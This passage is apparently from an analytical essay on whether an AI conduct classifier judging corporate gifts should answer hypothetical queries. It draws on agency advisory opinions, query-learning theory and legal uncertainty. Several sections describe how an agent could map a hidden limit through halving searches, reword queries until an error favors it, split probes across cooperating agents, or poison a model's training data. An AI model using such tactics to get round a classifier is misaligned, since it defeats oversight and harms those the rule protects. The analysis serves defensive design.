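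The inspector general requires people to certify their good faith, partly to stop them from asking about their competitors' practices. If ABC's plans were sincere, it could have signed the certification and still obtained a ruling on its competitor. The Republican National Committee's chairman welcomed the result even though it restricted a group on his own side.

The FEC kept the disputed standard but confined it to registered political committees like ABC and left other groups to a later rulemaking. According to the Los Angeles Times' *FEC Ruling Curbs Use of ‘Soft Money’*, three Democratic appointees and one Republican approved the opinion, and two Republicans, including Smith, dissented. New regulations superseded the opinion that November. The worry about making rules by opinion was therefore serious, but it arose over an advertisement with a finished script, so refusing hypotheticals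 would not have prevented it.

Whether a classifier's verdict can become a rule, as an agency's can, depends on how the classifier learns. A model like gpt-oss-safeguard applies a written policy, and its verdict on one gift doesn't change that policy. But if a model predicts jury decisions and its own verdicts are added to its training examples, they can affect later verdicts. A supplier could then submit a thousand sympathetic stories about giving expensive watches to retiring managers, and the model might come to treat expensive gifts as normal. The operator can prevent this by training the model only on decisions the jury actually made, and by choosing the jury's cases itself rather than letting askers choose them.

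Smith's point about public comment is harder to answer. A query to a classifier is usually private, and nobody else affected by the verdict gets a chance to object. If the written policy is vague, the verdicts fill in its meaning, and other firms may punish people based on them. This happens whether the present described in the query is real or imaginary. Openly revising the policy when verdicts show that it is vague is a better protection than refusing hypotheticals.

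### What a real dispute adds

Federal courts in the United States refuse abstract questions because the Constitution gives them power only over cases and controversies. The Supreme Court explained the difference between an abstract question and a controversy in *Aetna Life Insurance Co. v. Haworth* (1937). Edwin Haworth said he was totally and permanently disabled, which would have entitled him to benefits under his life insurance policies and excused him from paying premiums. Aetna denied that he was disabled and argued that policies had lapsed when he stopped paying. Haworth had not sued, so Aetna asked a court to declare who was right.

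The lower courts saw no controversy to decide. The Supreme Court disagreed, because the two sides had taken firm positions on existing facts and a ruling would settle their rights. It contrasted such a ruling with an opinion "advising what the law would be upon a hypothetical state of facts." A court could therefore rule before anyone had sued for money, as long as the dispute was real.

The constitutional limit has no bearing on a classifier, but lawyers also defend it on practical grounds. People with something to lose will look hard for evidence and for weaknesses in the other side's case. In *Baker v. Carr* (1962), the Supreme Court called this "concrete adverseness" and said it sharpens the presentation of issues. A real dispute also shows the court the consequences of its ruling and gives it a reason to decide no more than it has to. Not every legal system requires a real dispute. Canada's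 Supreme Court, for example, answers legal questions that the federal government refers to it.

Most of these benefits come from having two opposed sides, and a request for an advance ruling usually has only one. In ABC's case, the FEC heard opposing arguments because outsiders wrote in. An agent that asks a classifier about a real gift faces no opponent either, and it has a motive to describe the gift favorably. The agent drafting gift guidelines has less reason to do that with its hypothetical watch. If the operator wants an opposing argument, it can have a second model argue for forbidding the gift, whether or not the gift exists.

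Unlike imaginary acts, real ones have outcomes that the operator can compare with the classifier's verdict. After a supplier sends a customer a hamper, for example, the operator can see whether the customer complained or other firms stopped dealing with the supplier. A classifier that answered only hypotheticals would never get that correction, but answering them alongside real cases doesn't reduce it.

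### Shielding improper schemes

The agencies also fear that dishonest people will use a favorable opinion to protect themselves. One commenter asked the HHS Office of Inspector General for a grace period after an unfavorable opinion, during which a requester could end or restrict an existing arrangement without risking prosecution. The office replied that unscrupulous parties could then use the process to immunize themselves. It also refused to promise to return documents when a requester withdraws, because the documents might be evidence of a crime. Asking therefore carries some risk for anyone already breaking the law.

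CMS shared the concern about shields but considered the danger acceptably low in its own program. It explained in the Federal Register that it can approve only arrangements that comply with the self-referral law. The inspector general has more discretion and sometimes protects an arrangement that fits no safe harbor, because the risk of fraud seems low. Requesters can gain more from a clever description when the adviser has more discretion.

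An agent can exploit a classifier's mistakes by rewording its query. Suppose the classifier wrongly permits a forbidden gift in 2% of the ways an agent might describe it, and that these errors are independent. An agent that tries 50 descriptions has a 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64%, chance of getting at least one favorable verdict. It can then send the gift and show that verdict to anyone who complains. In practice the errors would probably be related, which could lower the chance, but an agent can also learn which wordings work. Of the agencies' concerns, this misuse is the strongest when a machine answers, because a classifier that treats every query separately would not detect fifty versions of the same request, as a human office would.

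An actual-transaction rule does little about it, since the agent does intend to send the present. Comparing each query with the agent's earlier ones would help more, as would letting a favorable verdict protect the sender only if the description was complete and accurate. The inspector general has a similar condition and can cancel an opinion retroactively if the requester left out a relevant fact that they knew or should have known.

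None of these worries is about askers learning exactly where the limit lies. The HHS Office of Inspector General came closest to that in 1998, when commenters wanted formal notice before an unfavorable opinion was issued, so that they could withdraw or change their plans. The office feared that such notice would waste its resources and let unscrupulous parties "test" hypothetical arrangements, but it did not say that the testers would learn too much. In the same reply, it offered to raise its concerns informally so that requesters could modify their arrangements and avoid an unfavorable opinion, which suggests that it was not trying to keep the limit secret.

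Neither the inspector general's 1998 rule, nor CMS's 2019 rule, nor the FEC's opinion for ABC gives as a reason for refusing hypotheticals that people could use the answers to map the limits of the rules. The closest warning came from an outside group, the Center for Responsive Politics. It urged caution in answering ABC because, as the Supreme Court had recently recognized, earlier FEC opinions had contributed to ways around the campaign finance law. The FEC had issued those opinions in response to requests it had accepted.

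## How a series of queries finds the limit

An agent can find the exact limit on presents to purchasing managers with ten queries if it chooses each price based on the verdicts so far. Learning theory, the branch of computer science that studies how much information a program needs to work out an unknown rule, explains why ten are enough and how the number changes when the agent may ask only about real presents.

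Angluin (1988), in *Queries and Concept Learning*, studied programs that learn an unknown set by sending queries to a source that answers correctly. In a *membership query*, the program names one case and learns whether it belongs to the set. In Angluin's poker example, the set contains every pair of hands in which the first beats the second, and the program names two particular hands. A query to the gift classifier is a membership query about the set of permitted presents. Angluin also defined the *equivalence query*, in which the program proposes a complete rule and learns either that the rule is correct or one case that it gets wrong. A conduct classifier answers only membership queries.

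### Halving the possibilities

A query about a $512 hamper leaves 512 of the 1,024 possible limits, whatever the verdict, and a query about the middle of those leaves 256. When the limit is $75, the search goes like this:

| Query | Price | Verdict | Limits still possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $512 | Forbidden | $0 to $511 |
| 2 | $256 | Forbidden | $0 to $255 |
| 3 | $128 | Forbidden | $0 to $127 |
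| 4 | $64 | Permitted | $64 to $127 |
| 5 | $96 | Forbidden | $64 to $95 |
| 6 | $80 | Forbidden | $64 to $79 |
| 7 | $72 | Permitted | $72 to $79 |
| 8 | $76 | Forbidden | $72 to $75 |
| 9 | $74 | Permitted | $74 or $75 |
| 10 | $75 | Permitted | $75 |

Finding one of N possible limits takes log₂ N queries, rounded up, because that many halvings reduce N to one. A finer scale adds few queries. If the limit could be any whole number of cents from $0 to $10,485.75, twenty queries would find it among the 1,048,576 possibilities.

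No method can guarantee finding the limit in fewer than ten queries. Nine yes-or-no verdicts have only 2⁹, or 512, possible sequences, so at least two of the 1,024 possible limits would produce the same sequence, and the agent couldn't tell which was right. An agent that correctly guessed a limit of $75 could confirm it with two queries, one about $75 and one about $76, but most guesses would be wrong.

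The agent needs fewer queries if it knows something about the limit in advance. People tend to set limits at round numbers, and this scale has only 41 multiples of $25, so six queries would be enough to find a limit that is one of them. The count also assumes that each verdict comes without a rationale, since a rationale that mentioned a $75 maximum would end the search after one query.

Halving works because prices have an order, and a classifier that permits a $75 present also permits every cheaper one. Angluin showed that without such an order, the agent may have to test options one at a time. If the classifier permitted only one of 1,024 unrelated gifts, each unfavorable verdict would rule out only that gift, and the agent might need 1,023 queries.

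### When the price is not the only factor

The timing of a gift can matter as well as its price. If the classifier had a separate price limit for each of the 64 days before a contract award, the agent could find them all in at most 640 queries by running one ten-query search for each day.

The agent would need that many queries only if the limits were unrelated. A trade body is more likely to write a rule with one limit until some date and a lower one afterwards. The agent could find the limit for the earliest day with ten queries and the limit for the last day with ten more. It would then ask about a present at the higher limit on different days, halving the possible dates for the change each time. The change could fall on any of 63 dates, so finding it would take six queries, for a total of 26.

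Rules about conduct often depend on combinations of warning signs instead of amounts. A classifier might consider 20 possible signs, such as cash, secrecy or a pending award, and forbid a present if it shows every sign on any one of five lists. The signs can combine in more than a million ways, but Angluin's method recovers all five lists with at most 100 membership queries. The agent starts with a forbidden present that its current guess at the rule would permit. It removes one sign and asks whether the present is still forbidden. If not, it puts the sign back. Once it has tried removing each sign, the signs that remain are exactly one of the lists.

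The method also needs forbidden presents that the current guess fails to explain. In Angluin's version, these come from at most six equivalence queries. Angluin proved that without such examples the number of queries can grow exponentially with the number of signs. Rulings on real presents can provide them instead, if the agent will accept a rule that is probably almost right. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025), a survey, includes this version among the established results on membership queries. The agent starts from real presents, but most of the altered ones are hypothetical.

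### When some verdicts are wrong

If the classifier errs at random on 10% of queries, a plain halving search will probably fail, because the chance that all ten verdicts are right is only 0.9¹⁰, or 35%. The agent could submit each query nine times and use the majority verdict, which would bring the chance of a wrong result below 1% but take 90 queries. *The Geometry of Generalized Binary Search* (2009) gives the general increase from such repetition as an extra logarithmic factor in the number of queries.

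In a better method, the agent keeps a probability for each of the 1,024 limits. It asks about a price that splits the total probability roughly in half. It then multiplies the probability of every limit that fits the verdict by 0.9 and the rest by 0.1, and rescales them all to add up to one. A wrong verdict lowers the true limit's probability without ruling it out, and later verdicts correct the mistake.

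This brings the count down to about 19. A verdict that is wrong with probability p carries 1 − H(p) bits of information, where H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p) is the binary entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For p = 0.1 the entropy is 0.469, so each verdict carries 0.531 bits. The agent needs ten bits, which takes 10 ÷ 0.531 = 18.8 verdicts. Dereniowski, Łukasiewicz and Uznański (2021), in *Noisy searching*, proved that a search can achieve this rate even in the worst case, apart from some smaller terms. Gu and Xu (2023), in *Optimal Bounds for Noisy Sorting*, determined how many more queries extra confidence requires. The main terms of their formula, which becomes exact only for very long scales, give an average of about 24 queries for an agent that accepts a 1% chance of error.

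Errors near the limit can be much more frequent than 10%. A language model that samples its reasoning afresh each time might permit a $75 present 55% of the time and a $76 present 45% of the time. If those two percentages held for all prices on either side of the limit, each verdict would provide only 0.007 bits of information, and the search would take about 1,400 queries. The agent could still learn the approximate limit with few queries if the classifier became reliable a few dollars away. *Sharp Noisy Binary Search with Monotonic Probabilities* (2023) covers searches in which the chance of a yes changes along the scale.

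A classifier that always returns the same verdict on the same text also repeats its mistakes. *Malicious Omissions and Errors in Answers to Membership Queries* (Angluin, Kriķis and colleagues, 1997) calls such errors persistent and points out that asking again doesn't help. The agent has to compare related queries instead, and even that may not reveal the exact limit. If the true limit is $75 and the classifier always wrongly forbids a $75 present, its verdicts look exactly like those of a perfect classifier with a limit of $74.

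Rewording the query may help. If the classifier's errors on "hamper," "gift basket" and "box of food" are independent, each wording is a separate chance for the agent to get the right answer, and the count of about 19 applies again.

For a single limit, random errors multiply the number of queries by a constant, about 1.9 when 10% of verdicts are wrong. For other questions, the increase can be larger. In *A Unified Lower Bound on the Noisy Query Complexity of Boolean Functions*, Gu, Li and Xu (2026) proved a general minimum for the number of queries needed to answer questions about n unknown yes-or-no facts that the agent can check only unreliably. Deciding whether a list of n presents contains any forbidden ones takes a number of queries proportional to n. Deciding whether the number of forbidden ones is odd takes a number proportional to n log n, because a mistake about any present changes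 the answer.

### Sharing the work

Ten agents that share their answers can make one query each, for the same total as one agent making ten. No single agent's record would show a search, so a cap on queries per agent would not stop them.

More agents can also save time. In an ordinary search each query depends on the previous verdict, but 31 agents can ask about 31 evenly spaced prices at once and narrow 1,024 possible limits to 32. A second round of 31 queries identifies the limit. The search uses 62 queries instead of ten but finishes in two rounds.

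### What the actual-transaction rule changes

How much an actual-transaction rule slows the search depends on how many presents the agent has to send and whether it can set their prices.

The agent finds the limit most slowly when it can't control the prices and asks for a ruling on each present as it comes up. If every price from $0 to $1,023 is equally likely, the agent can be sure of a $75 limit only after it has seen a $75 present permitted and a $76 one forbidden. That takes about 1,500 presents on average, and the chance of having seen both after 2,000 is about 74%.

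If the same 2,000 presents are all waiting to go out, the agent can sort them by price and halve the list with each query. The limit can fall in at most 2,001 places, and 2¹¹ is 2,048, so eleven queries are enough to predict the verdicts on all the others. Wang and Dughmi (2026) give the general result in *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries*. To misjudge at most a fraction ε of future cases, a program learning a single limit needs a number of verdicts proportional to 1/ε if the examples are random, or to log(1/ε) if it can choose them.

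A supplier with only seven presents to send gains much less from choosing which ones to ask about. It can learn as much from three queries as from rulings on all seven, but if the limit is near the middle of the scale, the remaining uncertainty averages about $250. The actual-transaction rule therefore slows agents with few deals far more than those with many.

The difference is smaller when the agent can set the prices itself, as with gift cards. After an unfavorable verdict it can plan a cheaper card, but after a favorable one it must send the card, and it needs another manager to continue the search. With k cards to send, it can therefore receive at most k favorable verdicts. The number of limits that q queries can distinguish is the number of sequences of q verdicts with at most k favorable ones, which is 1 + q + C(q,2) + … + C(q,k), where C(q,k) is the number of ways to choose k of the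 q queries. The same formula solves the well-known puzzle of finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall.

| Cards to send | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,023 |
| 2 | 45 |
| 3 | 19 |
| 5 | 11 |
| 10 | 10 |

With one card, the agent works down a dollar at a time and needs 949 queries to find a limit of $75, which takes about 16 minutes at one query a second. With two cards, it can start at $979 and come down in large steps until it gets a favorable verdict, then use the second card to search the last gap a dollar at a time. Five small suppliers with one card each could pool their answers and do as well as one supplier with five cards.

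The rule also makes the agent spend money on each favorable verdict. If the agent has ten cards to send and searches by halving, a limit of $75 leads it to send cards worth $64, $72, $74 and $75, for a total of $285. If the limit were $1,023, all ten verdicts would be favorable and the cards would cost $9,217. That expense might deter an agent that was only curious about the limit, but not one ordered to give each manager as much as the classifier permits.

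Choosing among real presents can take many more queries when the verdict depends on two or more factors. Suppose the classifier weighs a present's price against the number of days until the award, so that a straight line on a chart of the two separates permitted presents from forbidden ones. Wang and Dughmi show that an agent that can invent presents still needs only about log(1/ε) queries to find the line, while an agent that must choose among real ones may need about 1/ε, no better than with random examples.

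The difficulty arises if the pending presents lie along an arc on the chart. A straight line can separate any one of them from the rest, so a favorable verdict on one gives no information about its neighbors, and the agent may have to ask about each in turn. An agent that can invent presents instead asks about points away from the arc, where the verdicts help locate the line.

Choosing among real cases gives the large saving only if the number of cases that a class of rules can single out is finite. A case is singled out if a small change to the rule would reverse the verdict on that case and no other. With a single price limit there are only two such cases, the nearest presents above and below the limit, but with a line on a chart there is no maximum. Hanneke and Yang found this general test in 2015. Wang and Dughmi describe it and offer a conjecture, but no proof, about which rules a program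 can learn quickly from invented cases.

Real presents are unlikely to form a neat arc, but a similar problem arises without one. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) considers verdicts that depend on a weighted sum of many factors, where real cases follow a bell-shaped distribution. If there are 20 factors and the classifier forbids 1% of presents, an agent choosing among real ones needs roughly 20 ÷ 0.01, or 2,000, verdicts to find the limit, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms. It could avoid this only with a stock of presents that grows exponentially with the number of factors. An agent that can invent presents needs about 100 queries to find its first forbidden one, then a further number roughly proportional to the number of factors. Choosing among real presents works much better when the classifier forbids about half of them, but in an ordinary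 trade most presents are probably innocent.

### Small changes to a real present

An authority might answer questions about a real present and slight variations on it. The closest formal model is the *local membership query*, which has to lie near a real example. *Learning using Local Membership Queries* (Awasthi, Feldman and Kanade, 2018) describes each case by n yes-or-no features. A query is r-local if it differs from some randomly drawn real case in at most r features. With r = 0 the program learns only from real cases, and with r = n it can ask about anything. Awasthi and colleagues, who first proposed the model in 2012, give the example of a program that changes a few entries in a patient's record and asks a doctor for a diagnosis, since an entirely made-up record might make no sense to the doctor.

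The same idea applies to prices. If the agent could ask about any price within $10 of a real present's price, it would no longer have to wait for presents at exactly $75 and $76. When real prices are random, about one in 50 falls close enough to the limit, and the agent could then finish the search with a few more queries. This would shorten the wait from about 1,500 presents to about 50.

For rules with many features, the theorems show when local queries make learning possible in reasonable computing time, but they don't give exact counts. Awasthi and colleagues proved that queries changing a number of features proportional to log n are enough to learn decision trees of moderate size, if the features of real cases vary independently and none is almost always present or absent. A decision tree reaches a verdict through a series of yes-or-no questions, as many compliance manuals do. They also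 proved, under standard cryptographic assumptions, that each additional feature a program may change allows it to learn something it couldn't learn before.

Sometimes a program can learn a rule by changing only one feature of a real case per query. *Learning Using Local Membership Queries* (Bary, 2015) studied rules that forbid any case matching at least one of several combinations of features. The result holds only if some real cases match one combination so clearly that changing a single feature never makes them match a different one instead. The program changes each feature of such a case in turn and records which changes reverse the verdict. With 20 features, 20 queries reveal the whole combination. Bary also showed that learning these rules from random cases alone would be at least as hard as learning decision trees, which researchers believe is infeasible in general.

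Without such helpful cases, local queries may add nothing. *Distribution Free Learning with Local Queries* (2016), which grew out of Bary's thesis, makes no assumption about which real cases occur. It proves that for general rules of this form, changing as many as n^0.99 of the n features (about 933 out of 1,000) does not help. For decision trees, changing any fixed number of features does not help either.

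A more recent negative result applies even to unrestricted membership queries. *Limitations of Membership Queries in Testable Learning* (2025) considers programs that must check their own assumptions about which cases are typical, and whose target may not follow any simple rule exactly. If a certain problem involving noisy data is as hard as researchers believe, membership queries cannot make such learning fast for many kinds of rule. This setting is closer to that of an agent querying a language model, because the agent can't be sure that the verdicts follow a simple rule.

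### Borderline cases that nobody can judge

In 1992 Baum and Lang tried a query method on people. Bary describes the experiment, in which a program had to learn to tell one handwritten digit from another, such as a 5 from a 7. It took one image of each and searched the blends between them for the boundary. Baum and Lang expected people to make mistakes labeling one blend after another, so they let participants scan the blends with a mouse and click on the one that seemed to lie at the edge of recognizability.

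The method did worse than three standard methods that learned from ordinary labeled examples, and worse than a crude baseline that put the boundary halfway between the two starting images. It beat only a randomly tilted boundary through the midpoint. The method had shown promise when computers supplied the answers. In tests published in 1990, Baum and Lang contrasted it with a standard training method that had got stuck on large problems after fitting only 90% of its examples. According to Angluin and colleagues, people in the 1992 experiment gave very inconsistent answers about blurred images midway between a 5 and a 7, and psychologists find the same inconsistency when people try to say where other concepts end.

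Many researchers concluded that membership queries were useless in practice. Bary objected that clicking on the edge between two digits is an unnatural task, and that the program did not use additional ordinary examples. In Bary's own experiment, people judged whether tweets were positive or negative and gave some extra information, much as if they were answering 1-local queries. The program then performed better with fewer tweets.

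Baum and Lang's difficulty would not stop queries from finding a price limit, because a $76 hamper is no stranger than a $75 one. It is more likely to arise when an agent blends features, for example by describing a present that is half business sample and half personal favor. A human jury might give inconsistent answers about such a present, and a model trained to predict the jury would then have no consistent pattern to learn.

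Blum, Chalasani and colleagues (1995), in *Learning with unreliable boundary queries*, found methods that learned several kinds of rule even when answers to queries near the boundary could be wrong. One such rule requires a case to fall on the correct side of each of two straight boundaries. In a 1997 version of the paper, Blum and colleagues explained that a boundary may be "fuzzy" while the typical cases a program meets lie well away from it.

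Suppose there is a single price limit, and the classifier's verdicts are arbitrary within $10 of it and correct elsewhere. The ten-query search still ends within about $11 of the limit, so an agent that wants to be safe can stay $25 below the result. If the agent instead wants the most valuable present it can get away with, it still doesn't know the exact limit, and more queries about the same prices may not reveal it.

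### How a language model differs from a number line

A language model classifier may have no single limit. It might permit an $80 present, forbid a $90 one and permit a $100 one because the description of the $100 present sounds more like a business sample. A halving search still finds a permitted price next to a forbidden one, as long as the classifier permits the cheapest present and forbids the most expensive. But there may be several such pairs, and the search finds only one.

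The same price can also get a different verdict in a different context. A limit the agent found for a customer with no contract pending may not hold for one about to award a contract, or for the same customer a month later. If the classifier receives a transcript of the agent's work, as the reviewer for OpenAI's Codex does, two agents that ask about the same hamper may get different verdicts because their tasks differ. These differences make pooled answers less useful, unless the agents can give the classifier the same context.

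If the operator changes the limit during a search, the agent can reach a wrong answer without noticing. Suppose the limit is $600 when the agent asks about a $512 hamper, and the operator then lowers it to $75. The classifier permits the hamper but forbids every later price in the search, so the agent concludes that the limit is $512. Asking about $512 again would reveal the mistake. If the agent already knows the old limit and expects it to have moved by no more than $7, there are only 15 possibilities, and four queries will find the new limit.

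## Whether it is harmful for agents to know the exact limit

A determined agent can usually find the limit on presents, and an actual-transaction rule mostly makes the search slower or more expensive. Whether that is worth doing depends on what agents do once they know the limit. The agencies that refuse hypotheticals don't claim that such knowledge does harm, but one could argue that agents who know the limit move up to it, and that a present just under the limit does nearly as much harm as one just over it. Telling agents the limit would then raise total harm, even if the classifier would permit every present they send.

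Suppose 100 suppliers send gifts to purchasing managers without knowing that the limit is $75. Eighty cautiously send $40 gifts, while twenty guess too high and send $90 gifts, for a total of $5,000. If they all learn the limit and each sends a $75 gift, the total rises to $7,500. None of the gifts now breaks the rule, but if gifts sway the managers in proportion to their value, their total influence has grown by half.

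But with twenty cautious suppliers and eighty bold ones, the total would fall from $8,000 to $7,500. The argument therefore holds only if agents that don't know the limit mostly stay well below it.

### Moving to a known threshold

Income tax thresholds are published, and tax returns show whether people cluster at them, a pattern economists call *bunching*. In 2010 the economist Emmanuel Saez found that many US taxpayers reported almost exactly the income at which the earned income tax credit, a subsidy for low-paid workers, first reaches its maximum. The bunching came from the self-employed and did not appear among employees, whose employers also report their wages to the IRS.

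Crossing that threshold changes only the treatment of the next dollar. A gift limit is closer to a *notch*, where one extra dollar changes the treatment of the whole amount. In 2013 Henrik Kleven and Mazhar Waseem studied notches in Pakistan's income tax, which charged a higher rate on a person's entire income once it passed a threshold. Someone slightly above the threshold could take home less than someone slightly below it. Taxpayers clustered just below the notches, leaving a gap just above them. But most people who would have taken home more by earning less did not adjust, because of obstacles such as inattention and the difficulty of changing their income. An agent told to buy the largest gift card permitted, and able to choose any whole-dollar amount, faces almost no such obstacles.

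This evidence only partly supports the secrecy argument. The gap above each notch shows that many people just below it would otherwise have had higher incomes. Knowing the threshold led them to keep their incomes lower, just as knowing the limit would lead suppliers that send $90 presents to send cheaper ones.

In 2013, Raj Chetty, John Friedman and Saez came closer to measuring the effect of knowledge itself. They compared US neighborhoods where many self-employed people reported the income that maximized their tax credit with neighborhoods where few did. People who moved to a neighborhood where many did began to report incomes closer to that amount. Those who moved from such a neighborhood to one where few did were not less likely to report it afterward, which suggests that they had learned something and remembered it.

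Computer scientists study the same behavior under the name *strategic classification*. Moritz Hardt, Nimrod Megiddo, Christos Papadimitriou and Mary Wootters introduced the term in 2016 for a game in which a designer publishes a classifier and people then change their features, at some expense or effort, to get a favorable verdict. In one of their examples, the number of books in a home predicts how well a child will do at school. If a school admitted children on that basis, parents would buy books only to raise the count.

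A designer who knows how hard such changes are to make can allow for them. If any supplier can make a present look $20 cheaper by buying it through a discount account, the designer can block presents worth more than $75 by setting the limit at a recorded price of $55. The limit can be public, because the designer has already assumed that everyone will use the discount.

Secrecy can make that calculation wrong. In 2021 Ganesh Ghalme and colleagues studied what happens when people have to estimate a hidden classifier from examples of its verdicts. Suppose a supplier has a present really worth $70, which the designer means to permit, and believes that the limit is $60 when it is actually lower. The supplier uses just enough of the discount to bring the recorded price down to $60, and the classifier forbids the present. Ghalme and colleagues called the resulting loss of accuracy the *price of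 opacity* and found conditions under which it is always positive, so that the designer would do better to publish the classifier. In 2024 Lee Cohen and colleagues showed that releasing part of the information can also make a classifier more accurate, even though it makes manipulation easier.

### A penalty and an unknown limit

How far agents stay below an unknown limit depends on what happens to those that cross it. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, modeled a person who chooses how much of a risky activity to do without knowing where a court will set the limit. More activity brings more profit but also a higher chance of exceeding the limit. They found that uncertainty can lead people to do too much or too little. Later work usually credits the finding to Craswell and Calfee (1986), in *Deterrence and Uncertain Legal Standards*.

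One case in the 1985 paper has a fixed penalty, K, for any violation. If an activity level x brings a profit of B(x), and F(x) is the probability that x is over the line, the expected profit is B(x) − K × F(x). A person who wants to maximize it will keep increasing x as long as the extra profit exceeds K times the extra probability of a violation.

Suppose the furniture supplier gains $2 in profit, after costs, for every dollar it gives, and considers every whole-dollar limit from $0 to $1,023 equally likely. A present worth x dollars is over the limit with probability x ÷ 1,024, so each extra dollar raises that probability by 1 ÷ 1,024. If other firms' refusal to trade would cost the supplier $3,000, each extra dollar adds $2.93 to the expected penalty and only $2 to profit, so the supplier gives nothing. If the refusal would cost $1,500, each extra dollar adds only $1.46 to the expected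 penalty, so the supplier gives the full $1,023.

| Penalty | Limit unknown | Told that the limit is $400 | Told that the limit is $75 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3,000 | Gives $0 | Gives $400 | Gives $75 |
| $1,500 | Gives $1,023 | Gives $400 | Gives $1,023 |

If the supplier is told that the limit is $400, it gives $400 under either penalty and gains $800. Going over the limit would bring at most $2,046 before the penalty, which leaves $546 after the lower penalty and a loss after the higher one. Learning the limit therefore raises the gift by $400 under one penalty and lowers it by $623 under the other.

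If the limit is $75 and the penalty is $1,500, telling the supplier the limit doesn't change what it does, because it would earn $150 by obeying and $546 by giving a $1,023 present and accepting the penalty. Averaged over all possible limits, revealing the limit raises the present from nothing to about $512 when the penalty is $3,000, but lowers it from $1,023 to about $748 when the penalty is $1,500. The argument for secrecy therefore depends on a penalty large enough to deter agents that are guessing the limit.

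These results are extreme because every dollar is worth the same to the supplier. If later dollars bought less goodwill than earlier ones, a supplier that didn't know the limit might stop somewhere in the middle.

The effect of publishing the limit also depends on how the penalty is set. Calfee and Craswell found that if violators pay only for the harm they did beyond what the rule allowed, uncertainty about the line always leads people to do too much. Suppose the supplier loses $3 for each dollar over the limit instead of a lump sum. If it knows the limit, it gives exactly that amount, or about $512 on average. If it doesn't, the first few hundred dollars are unlikely to cost it anything, and it keeps going to about $680, where the chance of being over the limit is two in three. Publishing the limit would then make presents smaller. But firms that stop dealing with a supplier impose something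 closer to a lump sum, because they don't usually withdraw in proportion to the offense.

With a lump sum of $3,000, secrecy provides a safety margin that shrinks as the agent learns more. In a halving search for a $75 limit, the supplier, which always gives the largest amount it knows to be permitted, would give nothing after three unfavorable verdicts, $64 after the fourth query and $72 after the seventh. Most of the safety margin is therefore gone well before the agent knows the exact limit, and a classifier that hid only the last few dollars would achieve little.

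Firms with good lawyers seem to dislike legal uncertainty. In *Harmful, Harmless, and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, Baker and Raskolnikov observe that large corporations lobby agencies to clarify vague standards and will even accept less favorable rules if they are clear. *Probabilistic Compliance*, an article on uncertain legal standards, concludes that people tend to take more compliant positions when uncertainty is lower, but that the market for legal advice tends to reduce compliance over time. Both findings could apply to agents that query a classifier, since its verdicts make the rule more certain and are also a form of legal advice that takes very little effort to get.

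### Going close to a line on purpose

With any limit on a smooth scale, an act just under the limit does nearly as much harm as one just over it, as with a $75 present and a $76 one. Whoever sets the limit can take this into account. A trade body that expects every supplier to send as much as it permits can choose a limit at which that would be tolerable. A supplier that sends a $75 present then does only what the trade body has already accepted.

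Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes took a similar view in *Superior Oil Co. v. Mississippi ex rel. Knox* (1930), a U.S. Supreme Court case. The company sold gasoline to shrimp packers in Biloxi, Mississippi, who carried it on their own boats to fishermen in Louisiana. The company had the boats' masters sign papers saying that it still owned the gasoline until delivery in Louisiana, hoping to turn a local sale into interstate commerce and so avoid Mississippi's tax. Holmes wrote that the wish to avoid the tax did not matter, because the point of a line in the law is that you may go "as close to it as you can if you do not pass it."

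The company lost anyway. It had handed over the gasoline in Biloxi, the packers could do what they liked with it, and the papers served only to make the sale look different. Holmes allowed people to approach a line, but not to redescribe an act that had already crossed it. An agent that describes a forbidden hamper so that it looks acceptable is doing what the company did.

Courts have been less generous to people who approach a line that isn't clear. In *Boyce Motor Lines, Inc. v. United States* (1952), a regulation told drivers carrying explosives or inflammable goods to avoid tunnels and crowded streets "so far as practicable." Prosecutors charged a company with three trips through New York's Holland Tunnel with a truckload of inflammable carbon bisulphide. A lower court found the regulation too vague and threw out the charges. The Supreme Court allowed them by six votes to three, according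 to Ballotpedia's *Boyce Motor Lines, Inc. v. United States*. It held that someone who deliberately goes "perilously close" to forbidden conduct can fairly bear the risk of crossing the line. To convict, however, the government had to prove that the company knew of a practicable, safer route or had willfully failed to look for one.

The British judge Lord Morris put the point more memorably in *Regina v Knuller (Publishing, Printing and Promotions) Ltd*, a case reported in 1973 against the publisher of a magazine that carried advertisements for homosexual services. He said that people who skate on thin ice should not count on a sign to mark the exact place where it will break. Thomson and Griffiths, in *Reg. v. Withers*, quote the remark as an example of the hard line that the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, took on uncertainty. The judges had rejected the objection that conspiracy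 to corrupt public morals was too uncertain to be a crime, and had left juries free to apply their own moral standards. A classifier that predicts a jury's decisions would produce the same kind of uncertainty, except that an agent could query it before acting.

Leiden Law Blog's *Skating on thin ice* (2013) objects that the metaphor makes the reasoning sound fairer than it is. Thin ice is a natural hazard, whereas legislators are responsible for how clear their rules are. If even specialist lawyers can't tell whether an act is lawful, people may give up lawful acts too. The post concludes that people should either be able to get an authoritative interpretation from a court beforehand or be excused for their mistake about the law.

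None of these cases involved an authority that knew exactly where a line was and hid it. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller would have objected to such secrecy. In *The Morality of Law* (1964), he listed failure to publicize rules as one of eight ways a ruler can fail to make law at all. He thought publication worthwhile even if only one person in a hundred reads the rules, partly because the others often follow that person's example. Publication also allows people to criticize the rules and to notice when officials ignore them. If the gift limit were secret and the classifier forbade a small supplier's $60 present, the supplier could not tell whether the classifier had applied the limit correctly or made a mistake.

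The limit is also hard to keep secret because of how a conduct classifier works. The firms that punish improper presents must be able to learn the verdicts on them, and those firms also send presents. When a supplier loses its customers over an $80 hamper, the rest of the trade learns something about the limit.

In 2010 the philosopher Seana Shiffrin made a better case for leaving some lines unclear. She argued that vague legal standards, such as a duty to act in good faith, can make people think about the moral reasons behind a rule. A supplier told to keep its presents "reasonable" has to consider how they might affect the purchasing manager's judgment, while one told to stay under $75 only has to check the price. But Shiffrin was defending openly vague standards, and her argument depends on how people respond to them. The profit-maximizing supplier in the penalty example never thinks about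 the manager. It considers only the chance of a penalty, and hiding a precise limit from it only changes that chance.

### Secret tests for banks

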